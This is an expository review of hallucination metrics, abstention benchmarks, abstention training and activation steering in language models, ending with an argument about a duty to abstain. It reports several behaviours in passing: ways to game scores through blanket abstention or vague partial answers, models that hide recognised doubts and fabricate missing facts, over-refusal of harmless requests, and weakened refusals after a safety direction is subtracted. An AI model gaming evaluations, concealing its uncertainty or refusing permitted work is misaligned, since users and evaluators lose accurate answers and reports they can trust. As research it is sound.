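For a multiple-choice question, researchers can often read off the probability that a model gives to each option. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, adds "I don't know" to the options and scores the whole set of probabilities. In its basic form, the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) is

(*p*ᶜ − *P*ʷ) · (1 − *p*ⁱᵈᵏ)

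where *p*ᶜ is the probability of the correct option, *P*ʷ is the total for the wrong options, and *p*ⁱᵈᵏ is the probability of "I don't know". The score runs from −1 to 1, and a model that is certain it doesn't know scores 0. Weights on *p*ᶜ and *P*ʷ can change the threshold at which guessing pays, which is 0.5 by default.

Burns compares two models that each assign 40% probability to the correct option. The first assigns 59% to wrong options and 1% to "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The second assigns 21% to wrong options and 39% to "I don't know", and scores 0.12. Both would count as equally accurate, since each model's most probable answer is the correct one.

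DCS also penalises one kind of lucky guess. If a model assigns 26% probability to the correct option and 73% in total to three wrong ones, ordinary marking would count its answer as right, but its DCS is −0.47.

However, DCS doesn't reward honest probabilities. Suppose a model's confidence is 60% in one option and 40% in another. Its expected score is 0.04 if it reports those probabilities and 0.20 if it puts 100% on the first option. Under the default weights, a model scores best by putting 100% on any answer with a better than even chance of being right, and otherwise putting 100% on "I don't know". Burns intends DCS to encourage trustworthy behaviour rather than accurate probabilities, but BAS would be better for a user who wants to know how sure the model is.

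If A and B put all their probability on a single option each time, DCS is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions. A then scores 0.20 and B scores 0.48.

Burns applied DCS to 12 existing benchmarks and six models. On half of the benchmarks, all six models scored below zero. Burns interprets this as a strong tendency to hallucinate, but a model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores −0.5 without being confident in any of them. Some of the low scores may come from models that were unsure but didn't use the new option to abstain.

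### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

The company Artificial Analysis publishes the best-known current scores of this kind. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software, and the model has to answer from memory. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three main figures:

- **Accuracy:** the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly.
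- **Net score:** the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which is the penalty scheme with *t* = 0.5.
- **Hallucination rate:** wrong answers divided by all responses that aren't correct, which include partial answers and abstentions.

The third figure, the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers plus abstentions, not the share of answers that are wrong. System A gives 40 wrong answers and never abstains, so its rate is 40/40, or 100%. B's is 6/46, or 13%. A system that got 99 questions right and guessed wrongly on the last would also have a rate of 100%.

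The rate can rise when a model improves. If B learned the answers to 20 of the questions on which it now abstains, it would still make six errors, but among 26 responses that aren't correct instead of 46, so its hallucination rate would rise from 13% to 23%.

When the benchmark began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the leading models had net scores slightly above zero. By 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the second lowest, at 11%.

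Carbon and Fable 5.1 are a real example of the contrast between B and A. The published figures imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Fable 5.1, the most accurate model, got 68% right and 22% wrong. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was therefore about 69%. Carbon scores higher with the benchmark's penalty of 1, but Fable 5.1 would score higher if the penalty were below about 0.5, which corresponds to a threshold of about 35%.

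A model can become more willing to abstain without losing accuracy. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy.

These results now affect a general ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. On this scale A would score 6 of the 15 points and B about 9.8, so developers have some reason to prefer B.

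### Does telling a model the score change what it does?

A stated penalty is useful only if models respond to it, as GPT-5-mini did in the SimpleQA comparison. When Kalai and colleagues told it that only right answers earned credit and that it should make its best guess, its abstentions fell from 63.2% of questions to 1.5%. It got 76.7% wrong and 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini got right under the same instructions.

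Kalai and colleagues also tested four stronger models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a penalty of 1, all four scored higher when the question stated the scoring. The average score per question rose from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4, but only from 0.43 to 0.46 for Gemini. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero even though the question stated the scoring. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

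In the same experiment, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied announced payoffs in more detail in *I-CALM*. They asked the model for its confidence, told it the payoffs, and gave it five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and abstaining earned 0.4. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, answering has the higher expected score when *p* − (1 − *p*) is more than 0.4, so the model should answer only when it is more than 70% confident.

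The evaluation also tested whether models abstain on the right questions, by making them give their best guess after each abstention. A model that abstains well withholds its wrong answers and gives its right ones.

On PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions when given the full prompt. It withheld 64% of the answers it would have gotten wrong and gave 81% of those it would have gotten right. When the prompt simply told it to reply "I don't know" if unsure, it withheld 88% of the wrong answers but gave only 47% of the right ones. With that simple instruction, the small model Llama 3 8B abstained on 99.8% of the questions.

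Each part of the prompt contributed. Without the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions, and the error rate among its answers rose from 36% to 43%. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25%.

Zong and colleagues report that abstention quality was 28.7% higher on average than with a simple confidence threshold at the same coverage. Most of that gain came from Llama. Abstention quality was 16% higher for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but 8% lower for GPT-5 mini.

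The models also still answered far too often. Under the announced payoffs, the full prompt raised GPT-5 mini's average score from about −0.05 to 0.34, Gemini's from 0.11 to 0.37 and Llama's from −0.34 to 0.21, but always abstaining would have earned 0.40.

Tests with extreme payoffs suggest that the models don't calculate the expected payoff of answering. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini, along with the confidence above which answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining.

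| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above | Would-be errors withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 made almost no difference. Raising the reward for abstaining did, but the model still gave two-thirds of its right answers even when each one earned 39 points less than abstaining. Announced payoffs can therefore make a model more cautious, but an operator can't rely on the model to apply the stated threshold, and enforcing the threshold with ordinary code is more predictable.

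### Ways to game the scores

A system that abstained on all 100 questions would score 0 with any penalty, which beats A's −60 at a threshold of 0.75. That is reasonable, because a user with that threshold would be better off without A. But this system would also have a hallucination rate of 0%, better than B's. In an early September 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, while GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score.

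The weighting in the Intelligence Index doesn't fully prevent this. A system that always abstained would get no points for accuracy and all 5 points for its hallucination rate, almost matching A's total of 6. Publishing accuracy or coverage beside the hallucination rate makes this strategy obvious, and requiring a minimum coverage would rule it out.

The choice of questions also affects the scores. If a tester added 100 questions that everyone gets right, A's total at a threshold of 0.75 would rise from −60 to 40, and A would then score better than a system that always abstains. Adding unanswerable questions favors abstaining, which is how always abstaining could score 50% in Zhang and Sun's test.

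Testers can also change the mix of questions for good reasons. Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy when it made version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, and most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed. Net scores are therefore comparable only on the same set of questions. Developers could also train on the public questions, but the 86 models tested at the launch of version 1.1 did about equally well on the public and private ones.

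A third method is to give an answer that is hard to mark as wrong. A system asked when the bridge opened could reply "in the mid-1930s". If the grader counts this as a partial answer, the reply lowers the hallucination rate just as an abstention would. If A turned all 40 of its wrong answers into partial ones, its rate would drop from 100% to zero.

Graders can also accept wrong answers. Many benchmarks use language models to mark answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that these models sometimes pass long, incorrect responses, even in mathematics. Graders may also miss an invented source. In AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work with the same weight in the Intelligence Index as AA-Omniscience, graders do some of the marking without access to the sources that the work cites. For that marking, Artificial Analysis instructs them to check only that citations are present, specific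 and well formed.

### Right answers without support

Even a grader who always recognises a right answer can reward the wrong behaviour in an evidence-checking oracle. The table reuses the example of the invented bridge, where set 1 covers only its construction and set 2 also covers its opening by the mayor in 1935.

| Answer released | Marked for correctness | Marked for evidence |
|---|---|---|
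| "1935", given set 2 | Right | Supported |
| "1935" from memory, given set 1 | Right | Unsupported |
| "1935", given set 2, but a clerk mistyped the year | Wrong | Supported |
| "1934", given set 1 | Wrong | Unsupported |

The two methods give different results in the middle rows. Accuracy, the *t*/(1 − *t*) penalty, BAS and AA-Omniscience all depend on correctness, so they reward the unsupported answer in the second row. DCS would penalise it only if the model gave "1935" a low probability, so a model that produces the date from memory with high confidence gets full marks.

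The difference could be large. Suppose that 9 of B's 54 right answers and all 6 of its wrong ones lacked support. With a penalty of 3 for each unsupported answer, B would score 45 − 3 × 15 = 0 instead of 36.

Abstentions raise the same problem. Zong and colleagues' test counts an abstention as good if the model's best guess turns out to be wrong. This suits a model that answers from memory, where the aim is to withhold likely errors. But if an oracle with set 1 withholds "1935", the test would count the abstention as a mistake because the forced guess would be right, even though set 1 gives no grounds for the answer. An oracle's abstention should count as right when the evidence is insufficient, whatever the guess would have been. The paired questions in Zhang and Sun's test come closer to this, because removing a required fact makes abstention the right response.

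Kalai and colleagues' formula can be adapted by giving 1 point for a supported answer, 0 for abstaining, and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for an unsupported answer. The threshold *t* then applies to the probability that the evidence supports the answer. An oracle that abstains when the evidence settles the question still misses a point. The main drawback is that someone has to compare each answer with its evidence set, which takes much longer than comparing it with an answer key.

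Some benchmarks already check answers against evidence. Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, sets 120 legal tasks and compares the finished work with the source documents. Work that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. Work that honestly leaves a gap also gets no credit if a judge finds that it fails a requirement. The benchmark therefore removes the reward for inventing an answer without giving credit for admitting that the documents don't contain one.

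## How well language models abstain, and what training changes

Many chatbots have no separate oracle, so the language model that writes an answer also decides whether to give one. The better the model is at deciding this, the less an oracle can add. Researchers have measured how often models abstain when they should, and developers have tried to train them to do so more reliably.

### Questions that have no definite answer

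Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models. In their opening example, someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog whose prescription is 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The questions fall into six groups:

- **Unknown answer:** nobody has an agreed answer.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue.
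- **Stale information:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- **Subjective:** the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- **Underspecified context:** the accompanying text lacks a key detail.
- **Underspecified intent:** the question doesn't make clear what the user wants.

Any response that avoided a definite answer, including a request for clarification, counted as an abstention. The main measure, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, ranged from nearly 100% on a set of famous unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models did no better. Versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

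Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models' abstention was 24% lower on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training helps most. The team made problems in these subjects unanswerable by deleting the background information and leaving only the final question. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and answered anyway. Giving one of them, s1.1, more room to reason raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

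Two pairs of models are a small sample, but another model, Tülu 3, gives a clue to the cause because its developers released a copy from each stage of training. The early stages, which used example responses and then comparisons between better and worse responses, improved abstention on most kinds of question, but not on those with underspecified context. The last stage rewarded the model for answers that software could verify as correct, and abstention got worse. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about benchmarks, since a model rewarded only for correct answers gets no reward for abstaining.

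The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are a weak guide to current ones. Newer models may well do better, as GPT-6 Astra did on AA-Omniscience, but that benchmark doesn't test whether models recognise a false premise or a missing detail.

### When the supplied text is insufficient

Underspecified context, where the model has documents but they don't settle the question, is the group closest to an oracle's work. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a text sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. They had people label 115 difficult pairs of questions and texts by this definition. In 52 of them the text was insufficient, although it often mentioned the people or places in the question. The table shows how many of those 52 questions each of five models got wrong, got right or declined to answer.

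| Model | Wrong | Right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 12 | 32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 | 4 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18 | 5 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 5 | 28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21 | 5 | 26 |

GPT-4o gave the fewest wrong answers, but the text didn't support its right answers either, so by the standard of evidential warrant those were also mistakes. Counting both right and wrong answers, GPT-4o answered 20 of the 52 questions without enough evidence, while Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 14.

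Right answers were much more common on three larger benchmarks, where Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled each text as sufficient or insufficient. The leading models correctly answered roughly 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient texts. They answered many of these from memory, but Joren and colleagues also found other causes. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess was often right. In other cases the text supplied part of the answer and the model supplied the rest from memory. For a question about which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series, the text listed the film's actresses but not their other roles. Some labels were also wrong, since Gemini's labels had matched the human ones only 93% of the time.

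Abstaining whenever the text was insufficient would have lost all these right answers, so Joren and colleagues' system combines the sufficiency label with the model's confidence. It raised accuracy among the released answers by up to 10% in some tests. This rule is reasonable for an operator who cares only about correctness, but an evidence-checking oracle couldn't use it, because a confident answer from memory might pass with no support in the text. The sufficiency label can't replace the oracle's check either, because it doesn't depend on which answer the model proposes.

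### Recognising ambiguity but answering anyway

A model may fail to abstain because it doesn't recognise a problem, or because it recognises the problem but answers anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested for these two failures separately. They gave ten models 1,000 questions from the dataset AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. A typical ambiguous question is "Who played Annie?", since different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

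Most models correctly flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when prompted to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but they nearly always gave an answer when prompted for one. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Such requests were even rarer when models were given relevant Wikipedia passages.

The contrast probably overstates how much ambiguity the models recognise. Most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct verdicts reflect a general tendency to see ambiguity when asked about it. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, judging roughly 90% of the clear questions correctly but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones. In the other half of the comparison, the prompt asked for an answer, which may have discouraged the models from replying with a question.

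Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar gap within single responses, where reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite final answer. Su and Cardie suggest that models learn to leave out their doubts because training rewards answers people find helpful, but they did not test this explanation.

An operator can exploit the gap by asking a model whether a question is ambiguous before asking for an answer. This should catch many ambiguous questions that the model would otherwise answer without flagging. The operator would then need to limit false alarms, or users would have to clarify questions that were already clear.

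### Offering "abstain" as an option

The form of the question also affects how often models abstain. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) took about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from two medical collections and prepared four versions of each: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with a key fact removed, and one with both changes.

The study measured uncertainty by the number of options in a conformal prediction set, which grows when a model can't narrow down the answer. For most models, adding the option to abstain increased uncertainty far more than removing the key fact did. Part of this effect may be mechanical, because the set can then include one more option. The result is still worrying, because losing the most important clue in a medical case should make a model much less sure of its answer, but it made little difference.

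Models also used the option to abstain unreliably. Human reviewers examined 49 questions with a fact removed and judged that a clinician should abstain on 38 of them. Models from the Qwen family abstained on only 5 of those 38, and on 2 of the other 11. This sample is small, and the study's basic prompt included a statement that one option was correct and an instruction to make a best effort to select it. Models might have abstained more often if the prompt had presented abstention as acceptable.

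Machcha and colleagues found that larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did little to improve abstention. The Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their reasoning mode on, which agrees with the AbstentionBench results.

### Searching for answers that don't exist

Many chatbots can now search for evidence, which helps when a question has an answer. But when it has none, a search can turn up pages that seem to supply one. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Each unanswerable question was paired with a similar answerable one. For example, "How many eggs do tigers lay?" was paired with a question about how many cubs a tiger has.

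Across nine models, a Wikipedia search tool raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. Xie and colleagues also report that it reduced correct abstention on the unanswerable ones by a relative 12.8%. Most of that reduction comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention on questions with false premises fell from 83.4% to 33.7%. The other eight models' average abstention rate on the unanswerable questions fell only slightly, from 52.7% to 50.2%.

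The content of the search results seemed to matter more than whether the model searched. Six of the models abstained on only 16% to 20% of the unanswerable questions when every relevant document appeared to support an answer. They abstained on 89% to 99% when every relevant document indicated that the question had no answer. Such documents are scarce because people rarely write about, for example, what tigers don't do. They made up only 13% to 22% of the documents returned for unanswerable questions.

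This comparison doesn't prove that the documents caused the abstentions, because a well-known misconception may be both easier to recognise and more likely to have a web page that corrects it. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents per question explaining why it was unanswerable, average abstention rose by only 3.6 percentage points. They suggest that the search tool may have ranked these documents too low for the models to see them.

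Changing the prompt worked better. Telling models that they could abstain raised average abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, and showing them examples raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones in the same conversation.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

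Prompts don't change the model, so developers have also tried training models to abstain. One approach is refusal-aware fine-tuning, of which R-Tuning is an early example. The developer tests the model on questions with known answers, labels those it can't answer "I don't know", and trains it on the result. The labels reflect what the model knew when tested, so they may become outdated if later training teaches it new facts.

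Adding such examples does not guarantee more abstention. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on 2,000 questions with accompanying texts, and replaced the answers to 400 of them with "I don't know". Before this training, the model abstained on 11.8% of the questions in the MuSiQue dataset. Afterwards it abstained on at most 2.2%, and the share it answered wrongly rose from 59.4% to about 75%. When all 2,000 examples kept their original answers, it stopped abstaining. The "I don't know" examples therefore had some effect, but not enough to offset the other 1,600, which trained the model to answer.

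This was not a full test of refusal-aware training, because the 400 questions weren't chosen based on what the model knew. In one version they were chosen at random, and in the other they all had insufficient text.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries many responses, and training makes those that earn a higher reward more likely. One such method, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. These rewards match Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a threshold of 0.5. Raising the reward for abstaining above 0 should make the model more cautious.

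In practice, the reward for abstaining gives much less control over how often a model answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, retrained TruthRL models with different rewards for abstaining and found that coverage barely changed. They cite two other studies in which models trained this way answered at similar, cautious rates whatever the incentives. An operator who wants such a model to answer more often can't simply adjust a threshold.

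Training a model to abstain may also fail to carry over to a new task. In Zhang and Sun's test of paired questions, Abstain-R1 did worse than a system that always abstains.

### Better abstention or better answers?

Zhang and colleagues compared models trained with TruthRL to the same models before that training, which used a confidence threshold to decide when to abstain. On ordinary factual questions, the trained models made fewer errors, even when both answered the same share of questions. The trained models might be better at choosing which questions to decline, or they might have learned to answer more questions correctly. The team worked out how to measure each effect.

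Suppose the original model gets a share *r*₀ of the questions wrong when it answers all of them. A trained model, or the original with a threshold, then answers a share *c*. Its error rate on those answers is

*r*₀/*c* − *A* − *D*(1 − *c*)/*c*

Here *A* is answering ability. It is the number of the original model's wrong answers that are now right, minus the number of its right answers that are now wrong, all divided by the number of questions the model now answers. *D* is distinguishing ability, the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. The formula is exact because an error can disappear only if the model corrects it or withholds the answer.

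The table gives an invented example with 100 questions, of which the original model gets 40 wrong. Both systems answer 70.

| | Original model with a threshold | Model trained to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions withheld | 30 | 30 |
| Original errors among those withheld | 24 | 24 |
| Net errors corrected | 0 | 7 |
| Errors among the 70 answers | 16 | 9 |
| Error rate | 22.9% | 12.9% |

Distinguishing ability is 24/30, or 80%, in both columns. The trained model has the lower error rate only because it corrected seven answers, which gives it an answering ability of 7/70, or 10%.

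Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with uncertainty thresholds, using three open-weight models on three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined to answer were ones the original model had got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a threshold on the probabilities of the answer's words, and 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers to the same question differ. TruthRL's remaining advantage over the semantic entropy threshold was its answering ability, which averaged 5.1%.

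TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select) separates learning to answer from deciding when to abstain. The first stage trains the model only to answer correctly, with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The second stage fits a separate confidence estimator and withholds answers that score below an adjustable threshold. The best version used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether the answer is right.

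At equal coverage, this version of TAPS had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. The lead over TruthRL is slight, and TAPS won only 17 of the 27 comparisons. Its practical advantage is that an operator can change the coverage without retraining the model.

TAPS depends heavily on its second stage, the confidence estimator. Its training penalises "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer, so it gives the model no incentive to abstain. Rewarding correctness also made Tülu 3 worse at abstaining. If a developer released the trained TAPS model without the estimator, users would probably get more guesses.

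The comparison also covers only questions with known answers, which the models answered from memory. It doesn't show whether a confidence threshold can detect a false premise, or a document with too little information to answer the question, as well as a model trained to do so. To test this, an operator would need to repeat the comparison with unanswerable questions and count unsupported answers as errors.

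### How different kinds of abstention overlap inside a model

Developers usually want a model to admit ignorance more often without refusing more harmless requests. Whether this is possible depends partly on how much the model uses the same internal mechanisms for admitting ignorance and for refusing. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) examined this overlap for the three grounds for abstaining in Wen and colleagues' survey: problems with the query, missing knowledge and human values.

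The team wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the reason to abstain:

- **Ambiguity:** "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" and the same question about the 2006 film.
- **Missing knowledge:** a question about who wrote an invented novel, and the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*.
- **Safety:** a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, and one for a tutorial on drafting a meal plan.

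As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. For each kind of abstention, Itai and colleagues averaged the activations over 64 prompts that called for it, did the same for their 64 partners, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, scaled to a length of 1, is an abstention direction *d*. They then steered the model by changing a layer's activations *x* while it was working:

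*x*′ = *x* + *m* · *d*

A positive *m* should increase abstention, and a negative *m* should reduce it.

They tested this steering mainly on Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, and it worked best in the middle layers. In one case, the model had confidently given a wrong date for when "the bill" introduced the Pledge of Allegiance. With the ambiguity direction added, it asked which bill the user meant. However, adding such a direction also made the model decline more questions that it should have answered. Random directions of the same size had no clear effect.

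Steering one kind of abstention often changed the others. Changing the knowledge direction affected abstention on ambiguous and harmful prompts, and changing the safety direction affected abstention on ambiguous prompts and unknown facts. Changing the ambiguity direction affected abstention on unknown facts but not on harmful prompts. In one example, the model expressed uncertainty about who played a fictional character in a film. After the team subtracted the safety direction, the model named an actress who doesn't exist.

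The directions overlap only a little. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.19 between knowledge and safety, 0.16 between ambiguity and knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. All three values are well above the 0.02 or so that random directions typically give.

The two models tested, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, are small, so larger models may differ. Itai and colleagues do cite a 2026 study by Son and colleagues that compared knowledge and safety refusals in three other models and found a large shared component.

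Because of the overlap, training a model to admit ignorance could make it refuse more harmless requests. Itai and colleagues warn that training it to abstain less, perhaps after users complain, could weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. Ambiguity looks like the safest place to start, because steering it didn't affect safety refusals. But steering adds a fixed vector to the activations, whereas training changes the model's weights, so training may have different side effects.

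A developer can find out by measuring four rates before and after training: abstention on questions the model can't answer, abstention on questions it can, refusal of harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. Matched pairs like those above suit this well, because a model that refuses both the lock-picking and the meal-planning tutorial has become too cautious. If abstention training raises the refusal rate on harmless requests, the developer can keep the original model and put the evidence check in a separate oracle.

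## Whether a system has a duty to abstain, and what it can do instead

Training and scoring can make a system more likely to abstain, but they don't determine when it should. A system has permission to abstain if its design allows abstention without penalty, and a duty to abstain if its design forbids unsupported answers. Given set 1 in the bridge example, a system with permission may still answer "1934", while one with a duty must withhold that answer.

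A machine's "right" to abstain means only this permission and implies nothing about the moral standing of machines. Strictly speaking, the duty belongs to the people who design and operate the system, because only they can be held accountable for a failure.

The argument for a duty has four premises:

1. People rely on a definite answer.
2. Relying on an answer is reasonable only if someone can check the grounds for it.
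3. The system can tell when the grounds are missing.
4. An unsupported answer does more harm than silence.

### Do people rely on definite answers?

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested people with six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI system, which was nearly always wrong because online text rarely mentions such details.

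In the first of five experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. In a later experiment, access to the AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 points and lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. Financial incentives made only a modest difference. When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and the AI's answer appeared automatically, they declined 7% of the questions, compared with 39% without the AI.

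This strongly supports the first premise, at least when people know little about the subject. However, Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test an AI that sometimes abstains, so their results don't show whether abstaining would make people more cautious.

### Must someone be able to check the grounds?

People use calculators and weather forecasts without inspecting the grounds for each result. This is reasonable because others have checked how often those tools are right. The second premise is therefore too strong if it requires separate grounds for every answer.

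A duty to abstain is more plausible when an answer could harm someone, as in the high-stakes domains to which Jülich limits his certificate rule. For ordinary questions, a measured error rate can be enough to justify answering if it comes from similar questions and users know that the answer relies on it. A general duty to abstain would then cover only answers supported by neither evidence nor a relevant track record.

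### Can the system tell when evidence is missing?

Prediction markets are a test case because their rules often require a yes-or-no answer. Traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so someone has to rule on whether it did. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave this job to three language models, one each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. For each of 1,189 questions with known outcomes, the models received the same web sources, ten at most, and each had to answer "yes" or "no" with a confidence score.

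One question was whether the S&P 500, an American share index, had risen above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026. It had, but every source the models received was a forecast from 2023 or 2024. All three models answered "no" because a forecast doesn't prove that the index passed that level. This lack of proof justified abstaining but not denying the claim.

Permission to abstain might have prevented this mistake, but other gaps in the evidence are harder to spot. For a question about whether the actor Glen Powell had hosted an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season, the models received ten sources that listed hosts but didn't mention him. All three models answered "no", although he had hosted one. The sources looked like the right evidence, and nothing in them showed that they were incomplete.

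Combining the models helped little because they tended to fail on the same questions. A vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best single model. When the models debated before voting, accuracy fell to 76.1%.

The third premise is therefore only partly true, and a designer can't reasonably impose a duty that the system can't carry out. An operator can more realistically take on the duty to measure how often the oracle fails to detect missing evidence, and to use the oracle only where that rate is acceptable.

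### Is silence safer than an unsupported answer?

Suppose an ambulance driver has to cross a flooded river and asks which of two bridges is open. The latest reports are several hours old, so they don't establish that either bridge is open. The system uses those reports and the rainfall since to estimate an 80% chance that the north bridge is open and a 30% chance that the south bridge is. If the system abstains, the driver still has to choose, and a random choice succeeds 55% of the time, compared with 80% for following the system's best guess.

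The fourth premise fails here because the driver can't wait for better evidence. In Chow's terms, the cost of abstaining is high. The driver still needs to know that the answer is a guess, so they can radio ahead or prepare to turn back.

Silence can also change people's decisions in ways that designers don't intend. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the records of real patients in acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. An AI model scored the likelihood of each condition. For some clinicians, the system hid the wrong scores and showed the message "the model defers to you". To imitate an imperfect check, it also hid a few correct scores, about 11% of those it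 withheld.

For the conditions with potentially harmful scores, clinicians working without AI chose the right treatment 62% of the time. This fell to 50% when they saw the wrong scores, and hiding the scores partly reversed the drop. But clinicians who saw the message left significantly more conditions untreated than those working without AI. They may have taken the missing scores as a hint that the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure, treating too little may do more harm than treating too much.

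The experiment supports withholding answers that are nearly all wrong. But an unsupported answer may well be right, so the harm from giving such answers depends on how often they are wrong and what people would do without them. The four premises support a duty never to present an unsupported answer as if the evidence had established it, but not a broader duty to stay silent in every case.

### How people respond to abstention

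Users often dislike abstention even when it protects them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people an AI system's responses to 18 questions. Some responses were right and some were false, and for most participants the system declined to answer two or four of the questions. People were most satisfied with right answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the right ones.

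Giving a reason helped only when refusals were rare. With two refusals, an explanation such as "I found conflicting information" raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues warn that training models on user ratings may teach them to guess.

Refusals also didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate. Participants had no reason to think they were more accurate, because half of them were false however often the system refused. The result therefore doesn't show how people would respond to an oracle that withholds mainly unsupported answers.

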